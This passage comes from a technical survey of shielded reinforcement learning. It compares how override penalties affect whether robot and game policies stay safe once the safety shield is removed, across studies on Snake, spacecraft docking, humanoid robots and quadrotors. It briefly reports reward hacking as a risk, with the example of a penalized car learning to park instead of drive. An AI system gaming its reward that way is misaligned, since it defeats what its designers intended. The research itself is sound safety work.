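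*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, the method that alternates imitation with steps toward the shield's corrections, is the most direct recent attempt to guarantee safety without the shield. Its theorem covers the version that recomputes the corrections before every safety step. If each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining violation, the violation approaches zero as the blocks of safety steps get longer. At 20 percent per step, ten steps leave about 11 percent of the original violation. This condition can fail because all states share the network's parameters, so correcting the action in one state can worsen it in another.

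The theorem applies only to the states in the training set. To be safe over a whole run, the policy would have to choose a safe action in every state it visits, including states that no demonstration covered. The theorem's conditions also did not hold in the racing experiment, so the drop in violations there supports the method but not the guarantee.

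## Do penalized policies stop proposing unsafe actions in experiments?

Penalties usually reduce the number or size of overrides while the shield is on, but they are much less reliable at producing a policy that is safe without it. For example, Markgraf and colleagues' penalized quadrotor policy still needed 46 corrections per episode and might crash without them. When tested without a shield, penalized policies did worse than policies trained without one in a 2022 study of the game Snake, but far better in a 2025 study of robot navigation.

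### Snake without the shield

Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color before its opponent finishes, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. If the two snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie.

A snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the shield calculates a risk for each direction at the next crossing. The risk is the probability of a collision within the next 15 steps if the snake moves as safely as possible after taking that direction. A strict shield blocks directions with a risk above 1 percent, and a permissive one blocks those above 50 percent. If every direction is over the threshold, the shield allows the safest one.

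The informed shields described earlier give the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked direction at each crossing. The learner picks from the remaining directions, so there is no override rate to measure.

The researchers trained agents with deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, for 270,000 steps. One agent had no shield, one had a strict shield without penalties, and two had informed shields, one strict and one permissive. Each of the four was trained with two sets of rewards. The risk-taking agent earned 10 for an apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie, so it could benefit from getting close to its opponent and cutting it off.

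Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the strict shield. The last column below is the difference between the two win counts.

| Training of the risk-taking agent | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on | Wins lost without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 | 43 |
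| Strict shield, no penalty | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict informed shield | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive informed shield | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies perform practically equally. Their win counts range from 906 to 925, but chance alone would move each count by about 9, so the differences mean little. The strict shield also prevented every defeat by collision, so the agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. Testing these agents only with the shield on would have suggested that the way they were trained did not matter.

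When the agents ran without a shield, the one trained without a shield clearly performed best. The agent trained with strict shielding and no penalties had 172 fewer wins and half the average reward. Adding the penalty recovered 78 of those wins and slightly more than half of the lost reward. The permissive informed shield recovered less, although that comparison changes the threshold as well as adding the penalty.

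The shielded agent learned something about danger from the penalty, but less than the unshielded agent learned from real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty comes too early. The shielded agent is penalized for an action that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent also receives a negative reward for the move that causes the crash. This gap between the penalized action and the danger may make the safety objective harder to learn.

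The comparison between thresholds gives this explanation little support. A permissive shield penalizes only directions that will probably end in a collision, so its penalties should fall closer to the danger than a strict shield's. If distance were the main problem, the agent should have learned more with the permissive shield, but its policy won fewer games. The permissive shield also gave fewer penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

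Two other explanations are conjecture. First, the shielded agents may have had little practice escaping the dangerous positions they reached once the shield was off, because the strict shield had kept them out of such positions. Second, the shield may have made a dangerous strategy worthwhile. All three shielded agents came to rely on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples at a distance. That strategy is sensible if a shield will block the fatal turn, but much less sensible without one.

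The cautious agent fits the second idea. It earned a reward of 30 for eating an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, lost 100 for a defeat or a tie, and got nothing for cutting off its opponent. It learned to keep away from the other snake. After every 10,000 training steps, the researchers tested its policy without a shield for 1,000 games and plotted the collisions. In these tests, the strict informed shield clearly reduced violations compared with the other kinds of shielded training. The permissive one did not, and its agent failed to learn the safety constraints, much like the agent that received no penalties. The agent trained without a shield still had the best results overall.

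Könighofer and colleagues concluded that a policy trained behind a shield needs the shield afterwards too.

### The same penalty with opposite results

Another 2022 study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues), shows how much the outcome can vary within one set of experiments. "Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for a shield. The researchers trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks and tested all of them with the shield on and off.

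In two of the tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from another one and must dock with it at no more than 0.2 meters per second. The speed limit is about 0.4 meters per second at 100 meters and falls as the spacecraft gets closer. For each proposed action, the shield simulates a backup controller taking over afterward. If the backup could no longer keep the spacecraft within its limits, the shield gives it control instead of allowing the action. The reward was 1 for docking and -1 for crashing, with a penalty of 0.001 for each step the shield overrode. The table shows results for PPO, averaged over ten training runs with 100 tests each.

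| Task | Override penalty | Successful dockings, shield on | Successful dockings, shield off | Return, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% | −22.4 |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% | −18.0 |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% | −23.5 |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% | 2.1 |

In three dimensions, the penalized policies did as well without the shield as with it. In two dimensions, the same penalty raised the success rate without the shield by 12 points but lowered the success rate with the shield by 19, and most attempts without the shield still failed. The returns also suggest unsafe flying. A failed docking subtracts only 1 from the return, and drifting away subtracts little more, so a return of −18 must come mainly from speeding penalties.

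The third task was to balance a pendulum. Every policy succeeded in every test, with or without the shield and with or without the penalty. The task reward already favored keeping the pendulum upright, which is also what the shield enforced.

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents were less likely to become dependent on the shield when overrides were penalized, but some still could, partly because of the random seed. The study did not vary the size of the penalty. Dependence was more common with PPO than with soft actor-critic, but the docking rewards had been designed with PPO in mind, and agents trained with soft actor-critic had trouble learning to dock at all.

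Their most reliable way to get a policy that works without a shield was to train it without one and penalize actual violations, which agrees with the Snake results. Shielding with an override penalty came second overall and often did better than the unshielded method with PPO. They recommend this second method when training itself has to be safe.

### Robots that run without the shield

The clearest success for penalties since then is CBF-RL, by Yang and colleagues. Its shield uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. In their navigation task, h is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle or wall. The shield limits how quickly h may shrink:

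rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

If α is 1 per second, a robot may approach an obstacle at up to 2 meters per second from 2 meters away, and at up to half a meter per second from half a meter away. If the policy proposes approaching at 1.5 meters per second from half a meter away, the shield reduces the approach speed by 1 meter per second and does not change the sideways motion. The override penalty described earlier is about 98 for that proposal.

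The paper's text describes the other safety term in the reward as a penalty for breaking the condition, but the printed formula gives a bonus for satisfying the condition by a margin. As printed, the term would reward moving away from obstacles even when the shield has nothing to correct. The experiments don't test the two terms separately, so the results below are for both together.

The researchers trained four policies, with and without the shield and with and without the safety terms, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. A successful run reaches the goal without hitting anything. For the last column, they repeated the training with random disturbances to the robot's motion.

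| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Success, shield off, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and safety terms | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Safety terms only | not tested | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% | 55.0% |

As in Snake, the two policies trained with the shield are almost identical while it is on, but with the shield off, the one trained without a penalty does worse than a policy trained without a shield, succeeding 38.7 percent of the time against 51.4. Unlike in Snake, adding the safety terms to shielded training raised success above that of the unshielded policy.

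Nearly all of the improvement came from the safety terms. A policy that received these terms but never had a shield reached 91.9 percent. Adding the shield raised this by less than one point, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 tests. The shield may matter more under disturbances, where the gap was 4.1 points.

Penalized training may have beaten unshielded training here because, unlike in Snake, the unshielded agent's reward did little to discourage collisions directly. The robot lost only 1 for hitting an obstacle and could earn up to 20 per step for progress toward the goal, whereas the snake lost 100 for a defeat, ten times what it earned for an apple. The safety terms therefore added information that the robot's original reward barely contained. Yang and colleagues did not test an unshielded robot with a large collision penalty, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

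The policy trained with both the shield and the safety terms also did not fully learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. It failed in 73 of 1,000 environments without the shield but in only 10 with it. The paper does not report an override rate, so it is unclear how often the shield was still correcting the policy in the successful runs.

The researchers then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine with no shield. In one test, the operator's command would have walked the robot into an obstacle, but the robot changed its speed to avoid it. For climbing stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the riser of the next step. The policy trained with CBF-RL climbed steps 30 centimeters high, while a policy trained without the shield or the safety terms caught its feet on them and stumbled. These demonstrations show that a policy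 trained with a shield can run on a real robot without it. They don't show whether the shield or the safety terms were responsible, because the comparison policy lacked both. The researchers also didn't report failure counts.

### Smaller corrections with the shield on

Mohnot and colleagues later adapted the CBF-RL penalties for humanoids that keep the shield at deployment, aiming instead for a policy that works well with it. Their method, CoFiT, fine-tunes an existing motion-copying policy with the shield running.

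The correction penalty has the same form as in CBF-RL but measures the size of a correction differently. It weights each change in joint torque by its effect on the robot's contact with the ground, posture and task, rather than using the straight-line distance between the proposed and executed torques. A correction that could upset the robot's balance therefore receives a larger penalty than an equally large one that could not.

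CoFiT's two smaller penalties apply to proposals that break the safety condition and to slack, the amount by which the shield relaxes its limits. Once the shield starts relaxing its limits, a more dangerous proposal may increase the slack instead of the correction, and a penalty on the correction alone would miss the added danger.

In a preliminary study with spherical obstacles, the correction penalty alone produced most of the available gain, and adding the condition penalty helped further. Adding a third penalty for slack, actual violations, or approaching the limit too fast made little difference.

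The main experiments used two existing motion-copying policies, TWIST2 and SONIC. All versions in the table ran with the shield on. Violations still occurred because the shield has an imperfect model, acts only at intervals, and sometimes relaxes its limits. The correction column gives the root-mean-square change to the joint commands, in radians.

| Fine-tuning | TWIST2, time in violation | TWIST2, correction | SONIC, time in violation | SONIC, correction |
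|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 23.8% | 0.857 | 20.5% | 1.202 |
| With the shield | 19.3% | 0.458 | 14.2% | 0.517 |
| With the shield and penalties | 15.5% | 0.343 | 13.4% | 0.495 |
| With the shield and constraint information | 5.0% | 0.251 | 12.4% | 0.405 |
| With all three (CoFiT) | 1.7% | 0.188 | 11.3% | 0.369 |

Training with the shield on reduced the size of corrections by about half, even without a penalty. Adding penalties reduced it by another 25 percent for TWIST2 but only 4 percent for SONIC. These figures don't measure how often corrections occurred.

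On the real G1, the researchers compared CoFiT with a policy fine-tuned without the shield. Both ran with the shield on while the robot reached toward a spot that a basketball partly blocked. The TWIST2 version of the comparison policy thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of its ten trials. CoFiT completed all ten and spent 8 percent of the time in violation, compared with 47 percent for the other policy. With SONIC, neither policy needed an emergency stop, and violations fell from 7.6 to 5.2 percent with CoFiT. Since the comparison policy had trained without the shield, the penalties or the constraint information, the trials can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

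The study is evidence that a penalty can make a policy and its shield work together more smoothly. It includes no tests with the shield turned off, so it doesn't show whether any of these robots would be safe on their own.

### What the policy can observe

The best-supported difference between experiments where the penalty works and those where it fails is whether the policy has the information it needs to predict an override. Mohnot and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a ball sits slightly to the left or right of the path that the robot's hand is about to take. If the policy's inputs are the same in both cases, it will propose the same movement. A penalty can discourage a movement that was bad in one case, but moving left is correct in one case and wrong in the other, so on average the penalty favors neither direction.

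The results fit this explanation. For TWIST2, adding the penalties cut the time in violation by a fifth when the policy had no information about obstacles and by two thirds when it did. For SONIC, the corresponding reductions were 6 and 9 percent, which are too close to the variation between training runs to be much further evidence.

The kind of information the policy received also mattered. The shield already calculates which changes to the action would move the robot away from a constraint and how much room is left before the constraint applies. In the preliminary study, giving the policy only the direction or only the remaining room was no better than giving it nothing, but giving it both reduced violations substantially. The full description, which also included the distance to the obstacle and the speed of approach, worked better than the exact positions of all the obstacles. A policy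 learns to avoid overrides more easily when it is given the quantities that determine them than when it has to work those quantities out from a map.

Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, tested the same idea with the shield off by training a simulated G1 robot to dodge balls. Each ball reaches the robot about 0.6 seconds after the throw, and a trial succeeds only if the ball doesn't touch the robot and the robot stays upright. A robot that stands still succeeds in 4 percent of trials.

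The experiments varied both what the policy knew about the ball and the reward. The policy received either the ball's exact position, images from a head camera that always pointed at the ball, or images from a fixed head camera, which can lose sight of it. A light penalty applied when the ball closed in too quickly on any part of the body. A heavier version added a penalty on the squared size of the correction a shield would make and another for letting the ball come too close. The table shows success rates in simulated trials where the robot walked back to its place between throws.

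| Information about the ball | No safety penalty | Light penalty | Heavier penalties | Heavier penalties, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 96% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Camera that follows the ball | 92% | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| Fixed camera | 86% | 89% | 76% | 90% |

The heavier penalties lowered success by 10 points with the fixed camera, but almost all of that drop disappeared when the policy had better information. Yang and colleagues theorize that the policy had to learn a constraint it could not perceive accurately, and learned worse evasive movements instead. A shield with access to the ball's exact position can still help such a policy, but no real robot in the study had that information.

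The results also show that accurate information about the ball's position is not enough to make a penalty help. Even with the exact position, the heavier penalties without the shield did slightly worse than no safety penalty, as they did in every other combination tested, including a separate set of trials that reset the robot after each throw. The light penalty helped with the fixed camera, but in the reset trials with exact positions it lowered success from 98 to 88 percent. The basic reward already encouraged the robot to keep the ball away from its pelvis, and a hit ended the episode and all further reward, so the policy may have had little left to learn from a penalty.

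The policy deployed on the real robot used the fixed camera and the light penalty, and it dodged 19 of 20 hand-thrown balls without a shield. This is a good result for internalization in a broad sense, but the light penalty depends on the motion of the ball and the body, and the policy was not trained with the correction penalty.

A policy doesn't always need a camera to learn a constraint. In the CBF-RL stair experiments, the robot couldn't see the stairs and used the position and motion of its joints to work out when and how high to lift its feet. During training, the critic received a map of the terrain, but the policy did not. Stairs are regular enough that the robot can predict the next step from how the last one felt. It couldn't detect a ball in flight this way, because it would feel nothing until the ball hit it.

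### What the task and the shield allow it to learn

Missing information doesn't explain the Snake results, because the neural network received the map, both snakes and the apples. The penalty helped more clearly when the learner had no reason to approach its opponent. This difference between the cautious and risk-taking snakes suggests that conflict between the task and the safety constraint also matters. In the pendulum experiment, the extreme case, the task and the constraint required nearly the same behavior, and no policy came to depend on the shield. This explanation remains conjecture, because the two snakes played on different maps and conflict with the task does not obviously explain why the docking penalty worked in three dimensions but largely failed in two.

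Whether a penalized policy stops proposing unsafe actions may also depend on how hard the shield's rule is to learn. In CBF-RL, the shield's decision depends on one distance and the speed of approach, so a small change in position usually changes the correction only slightly. In Snake, the decision depends on everything both snakes might do over 15 steps, and moving the opponent by one square can turn an allowed direction into a blocked one. The first rule should be much easier for a neural network to imitate. No experiment has yet varied the rule's difficulty while keeping the task the same.

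The timing of the shield's intervention matters too. Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results from shields that let the learner act freely until the last safe moment and then handed control to a backup. They attribute this to exploration, since the learner collects more varied data than when a shield keeps nudging it away from the boundary. But a shield can intervene too late, as the one-step rule did in the SAILR experiments on the half-cheetah.

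A larger penalty can help if the policy has the information it needs and the shield steps in at the right time. In the drone study, the policy could fly well without the shield at a penalty weight of 10 but not at a weight of 1. In the docking study, the penalty for an override was a thousandth of the reward for success. A larger penalty might have made the two-dimensional policies less dependent on the shield, but nobody tested this. The random seed would still have mattered, so a designer who plans to remove the shield has to run the shield-off test on the policy that will be deployed, even if others trained the same way have passed.

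## Does the penalty speed up learning, and does it cost return?

With the shield on, an override penalty raises task return in some experiments and lowers it in others. Shields often speed up learning, but few experiments separate the penalty's effect from the shield's. In theory, a learner can reach the best safe return without a penalty, provided the shield blocks only unsafe actions and stays on after training.

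### Grid worlds with ranked proposals

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners with and without a penalty for rejected actions in a 15-by-9 grid. A robot had to visit two colored regions in order without hitting a wall or another agent circling the center. It used tabular Q-learning with some random moves and submitted either one proposed action per step or a ranked list of three.

Only the robot that submitted three ranked proposals and received no penalty found the best path. With the penalty, the three-proposal version settled on a worse path. The robots that submitted one proposal also settled on worse paths, with or without the penalty.

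In a 9-by-9 grid, the robot also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shielded robot with three proposals and a punishment reached the maximum reward and learned faster than the unshielded robots. A large penalty for unsafe actions kept one of the unshielded robots from ever reaching the maximum. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why the punishment did no visible harm in this grid but led to a worse path in the larger one. The two results may be compatible, because the smaller grid had no shielded robot without a punishment for comparison.

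An optimal policy never needs to trigger the shield, so the penalty should not change which path is best. With enough exploration, Q-learning should find that path with or without the penalty. The worse path is therefore more likely due to incomplete exploration or chance than to a conflict between the penalty and the task. The paper does not report how many training runs the results represent.

Other experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield can speed up learning without punishing the agent for blocked actions. A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with such a shield than with no shield, and the shielded car never crashed. But in the submarine game Seaquest, shielding prevented violations without changing performance.

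### A benchmark with five algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms ten times each and compared the four kinds of record described in the first section. All the shields used the same set of safe states, which makes the comparison between replacement and projection fairer.

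The penalty was constant, but the paper does not give its size. The training curves show the original reward without the penalty, so a penalized learner doesn't look worse merely because the penalty lowers its score.

Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest override rate on the quadrotor, with both random replacement and projection. The table shows how the trained policies performed in 30 test episodes with the shield on. Each cell gives the result for the naive record, which has no penalty, and then for the penalized record. Rewards closer to zero are better.

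| Algorithm | Reward, random replacement | Override rate, random replacement | Reward, projection | Override rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 → −0.28 | 23% → 10% | −0.31 → −0.33 | 47% → 44% |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 → −0.21 | 12% → 13% | −0.25 → −0.22 | 26% → 26% |
| Soft actor-critic, continuous actions | −0.15 → −0.15 | 5% → 5% | −0.20 → −0.19 | 52% → 49% |
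| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 → −0.11 | 2% → 0% | −0.34 → −0.24 | 46% → 2% |
| Deep Q-learning, list of actions | −0.05 → −0.06 | 0% → 0% | −0.09 → −0.05 | 12% → 0% |

With random replacement, the mean reward across the five algorithms rises from −0.18 to −0.16 when the penalty is added. All of that gain comes from continuous PPO, and the other four algorithms together do very slightly worse. Even for continuous PPO, the gain of 0.11 is about as large as the standard deviation of the penalized result (0.12).

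With projection, the penalty almost eliminated overrides for the two learners that chose from a list of actions, but it barely changed the override rate for the three with continuous actions. This fits the earlier argument that once a learner with continuous actions proposes actions well past the limit, a constant penalty gives it no information about which way to adjust them.

That argument does not explain every result. When a failsafe controller supplied the replacement action, the penalty also reduced overrides for some continuous learners, from 27 to 8 percent for PPO and from 17 to 4 percent for soft actor-critic. Projection may make one override more likely to lead to another because it puts the system at the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step.

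Fewer overrides usually came with a higher reward, but not always. With the failsafe controller, the penalty raised the reward of PPO with a list of actions from −0.34 to −0.19. Also with this controller, the reward of continuous PPO fell from −0.27 to −0.31 despite the large drop in overrides.

The benchmark results also support the warning that on-policy learners should not store the shield's action as their own. PPO policies trained with the safe-action record and random replacement still triggered overrides on 82 to 86 percent of steps. Using both records was better, but much worse than using the penalized record alone. For PPO with a list of actions, the reward was −0.38 with both records and −0.11 with only the penalized one.

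The pendulum results give much less reason to add a penalty. Almost all policies had an override rate of zero after training, even without the penalty. Penalized policies had slightly lower returns in most comparisons. For example, soft actor-critic scored −0.10 with the penalty and −0.08 without it, under both projection and random replacement. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes.

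Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalized record when possible, but they warn that it could fail altogether in other environments because of *reward hacking*, in which a learner gets a high score without doing what the designer intended. For example, a car that is penalized heavily for overrides might park at the roadside if driving brings it close to the shield's limits. They also mention *goal misgeneralization*, in which a learner learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behavior elsewhere.

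### Why the best return does not require a penalty

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that shielding need not reduce the final return, even if the learner has no information about the shield. The theorem compares a shielded learner with the best policy that never enters a failure state.

The proof starts with the largest set of states from which a controller can stay safe forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. A *perfect* shield replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and passes safe actions unchanged, so it causes no false alarms.

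The theorem assumes that such a shield exists and that every episode starts inside the safe set. The environment's dynamics, the rewards and the shield must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. There are also some technical conditions on the states and actions. Under these assumptions, the paper proves three things:

1. Training is safe, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.
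2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the shield in place, if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. A policy within ε of the best return in the shielded environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same shield stays on.

The third result holds because the shield's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. If a' is the action the shield executes when the learner proposes a, then

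max over all a of [ r(s, a') + γ E[V(s')] ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')] ]

Suppose three safe actions are worth 8, 6 and 4, and the shield replaces either of two unsafe ones with the action worth 6. The five proposals are then worth 8, 6, 4, 6 and 6. The best value is 8, the same as if the learner could choose only safe actions. A penalty of 1 lowers the two blocked proposals to 5 and leaves the maximum at 8.

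Under these conditions, the penalty is therefore optional for the final return, because it cannot raise the maximum and, by the earlier substitution argument, does not lower it. But if the shield wrongly blocks the action worth 8, the best remaining value is 6, and no penalty can recover the difference.

A short calculation shows what the penalty adds if both learners get equally close to their own optimum. Let J* be the best safe return, J the learner's task return, and N its expected discounted number of overrides. A learner whose penalized score is within ε of the optimum satisfies

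J − βN ≥ J* − ε

The learner's task return is therefore at least J* − ε + βN, which is no worse than the theorem's guarantee without a penalty. The earlier bound of ε/β on N also applies. For example, with ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the learner loses at most 0.5 of return and has at most 0.5 expected discounted overrides. Without the penalty, the same bound on return doesn't limit the number of overrides.

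The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the penalized learner will reach the same ε in the same time. The paper leaves the speed of convergence to future work. Its convergence result also doesn't guarantee that every neural-network algorithm will find the optimum. In the quadrotor demonstration by Markgraf and colleagues, for example, the flat region past the safety limit kept the policy from reaching the best action.

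The theorem also does not cover safety after the shield is removed. A policy could propose an unsafe action at every step, for an override rate of 100 percent, and still earn the maximum return if the shield always substituted the best safe action. Without the shield, that policy could fail immediately.

### Testing the theorem without a penalty

The experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used a simulated car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square boundary. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving quickly along a circle inside a similar boundary. The researchers trained each method five times and did not penalize overrides.

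The two shields tested relied on the same kind of learned fallback controller. The first used a neural network to judge whether the current situation was safe enough to accept the policy's action. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a stop without a violation.

The simulation-based shield prevented every violation during task training. The other shield allowed some because of errors in its network, but fewer than the unshielded methods did. In Goal, both shields gave returns similar to those of unshielded soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Constrained policy optimization, also unshielded, reached similar returns only after much longer training.

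In Circle, the simulation-based shield produced faster learning and a higher return than the other shield or unshielded soft actor-critic. The researchers suggest this is because driving faster around the circle brings the car closer to the boundary. Unshielded learners therefore spend more of their training on unsafe attempts, which the shield turns into useful data. In Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the shield has less unsafe exploration to prevent.

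The gain in speed excludes the steps used to learn the shield. The fallback controller trained for 2 million steps, while the task policies were limited to 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. A designer can reuse the controller for many tasks if the car's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same, but for a single task, training it takes more steps than the faster learning saves.

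These experiments show that a learner can do well behind a shield without a penalty. They don't show whether a penalty would have made learning faster or slower, because none of the learners had one.

### Training and deploying with the same shield

The theorem requires the learner to train behind the shield that will protect it at deployment. The learner needs no information about the shield, but its training data must include the results of the shield's actions.

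In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained a robot without a shield in a small grid world, then placed new obstacles across its route and added a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop". The robot moved up to the obstacles and stayed there, so it was safe but never reached its goal. A robot retrained in the new grid found the shortest path.

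The robot failed because it had no experience of either the shield or the new obstacles. A penalty at deployment would not have helped, because the robot was no longer learning. Jin and colleagues instead gave the shield a model of the environment, which it used to simulate future moves and its own corrections. The shield then updated a temporary copy of the robot's Q-values and chose a better action. Looking one step ahead was enough for the robot to reach the goal by paths about 6 percent longer than the shortest ones, although each step took more computation.

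A simple stop action can work well when the danger soon passes. In another grid, a gate on the robot's route stayed closed until the third time step. The robot with the simple shield waited at the gate and then took the shortest path.

The earlier FAITH results are consistent with this, since the driving return was much lower without training behind the shield. Zhang and colleagues also froze a shield FAITH had already learned and trained PPO behind it. The results were similar to those of the full method in both test environments, which supports the idea that a designer can learn a shield first and then train task policies behind it.

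Learning the shield and policy together creates a problem that the theorem doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without the shield's corrections proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the stored training data and make a good shield harder to learn. An override penalty might reduce this problem, but they don't test one in their ablation.

### How the penalty could change learning speed

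A penalty can speed up learning by making bad proposals easier to distinguish from good ones. Suppose the best safe action is worth 8 and a random replacement is worth 6 on average. The gap is 2 without a penalty and 4 with β = 2. The number of noisy trials needed to tell two averages apart is roughly proportional to

(noise / gap)²

Doubling the gap therefore cuts the required number of trials to about a quarter, if the noise stays the same. But the penalty does not help the learner distinguish between two accepted actions, so it may not speed up learning much overall if those comparisons are the hard part.

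With projection, a blocked action earns the same task return as its replacement, so the penalty speeds up learning only if it helps the learner find a better safe action. With continuous actions, this can happen when the penalty's gradient moves proposed actions back inside the limit, where the task reward can guide them.

A penalty may be especially useful when the task gives almost no feedback. *Res-HIL* rewards a robot hand only for success, so penalizing the steps that lead up to each human takeover gives the robot information even if it has never completed the task. If the last step before a takeover loses 0.1 and the penalty halves with each step back, the two steps before that lose 0.05 and 0.025, although they may have been harmless.

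Penalties can also make learning less reliable. In the pendulum experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, a penalty weight of 0.5 almost eliminated A2C's overrides, but with a weight of 1, A2C averaged 51 overrides per episode, with a standard deviation of 80. This spread suggests that the policies avoided overrides in some cases but triggered them almost constantly in others.

In the drone study, the penalty was not the main reason for faster learning. In Snake, the training curves plotted safety without the shield, so they cannot show how quickly the penalized agents learned to play with the shield on.

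### Results with and without a penalty

The table collects comparisons from this and earlier sections. All policies were tested with the shield on, and arrows show the change from no penalty to a penalty. A dash means that the results described here do not isolate the penalty's effect on learning speed. The last row instead compares shielding without a penalty to training without a shield.

| Study and task | Shield | Penalty | Learning speed | Return or success |
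|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 15-by-9 grid | Replacement, three ranked proposals | Punishment for each rejected proposal | — | Best path → worse path |
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Random replacement | Constant | Better average training performance | −0.18 → −0.16 |
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Projection | Constant | Better average training performance | −0.24 → −0.21 |
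| Krasowski and colleagues, pendulum | Replacement and projection | Constant | — | Slightly lower in most comparisons |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, simulated drone | Predictive filter | Squared distance | Largest gains came from other changes | Higher |
| Markgraf and colleagues, quadrotor with TD3 | Projection | Squared distance, best weight | — | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Markgraf and colleagues, building with TD3 | Projection | Squared distance, best weight | — | −16.1 → −18.7 |
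| Markgraf and colleagues, pendulum with A2C | Projection | Squared distance, weight 0.5 | — | −177 → −25 |
| Hamilton and colleagues, docking in two dimensions with PPO | Backup controller | 0.001 per override | — | 92% → 73% |
| Hamilton and colleagues, docking in three dimensions with PPO | Backup controller | 0.001 per override | — | 50% → 89% |
| Könighofer and colleagues, risk-taking Snake agent | List of safe actions | 100 per blocked direction | — | 93.3 → 97.5 |
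| Yang and colleagues, robot navigation | Projection | Size of correction, plus a safety term | — | 98.8% → 99.0% |
| Mohnot and colleagues, TWIST2 humanoid | Corrects joint commands | Size of correction, plus two smaller terms | — | Position error rose from 3.8 to 5.5 cm |
| *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Goal and Circle | Learned fallback controller | None | Faster in Circle with the simulation-based shield | Similar to or higher than without a shield |

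The largest gains tend to come from learners that did poorly without a penalty, such as A2C on the pendulum and PPO on three-dimensional docking. Learners that already did well had less to gain, and some got worse. Part of this pattern may be chance, because an unusually bad set of training runs will probably improve when repeated, with or without a penalty. A designer who wants only a higher return with the shield on should therefore compare several unpenalized runs with several penalized ones before keeping the penalty.

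## What does the learner pick up from a shield that is wrong or partly hidden?

An override penalty teaches the learner the shield's rule, including any mistakes in it. Many of these mistakes come from the shield's model of the environment. The water tank's shield assumes an inflow of up to 2 liters a second, so it blocks opening the valve above 93 liters. If the real pipe never delivers more than 1 liter a second, opening is safe up to 96 liters, and every override between 93 and 96 is a false alarm. If the pipe can deliver 3 liters a second, the shield still allows opening at 93 liters, even though this can raise the level to an unsafe 102.

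Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield meant to keep a system out of bad states still works if its model includes every transition that can happen, even if it also includes some that can't. Extra transitions can make the shield block safe actions, but a missing one can lead to an accident, so cautious designers tend to accept some unnecessary blocking.

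### Harmless actions that the shield blocks

Suppose the tank holds 95 liters and the inflow never exceeds 1 liter a second. Keeping the valve closed is worth 8, and opening it would be worth 10. The shield is blocking a harmless action worth g = 2 more than its replacement.

| Proposal at 95 liters | Shield on, β = 0 | Shield on, β = 1 | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep closed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
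| Open | 8 | 7 | 10 |

While the shield is on, no policy can get more than 8 here, so the penalty doesn't reduce task return. But the penalized policy learns to keep the valve closed, so after the designer removes the shield, it will still earn 2 less than it could. Without the shield, an unpenalized policy that chose at random would average 9 at this level, but at 98 liters it might open the valve and cause a spill.

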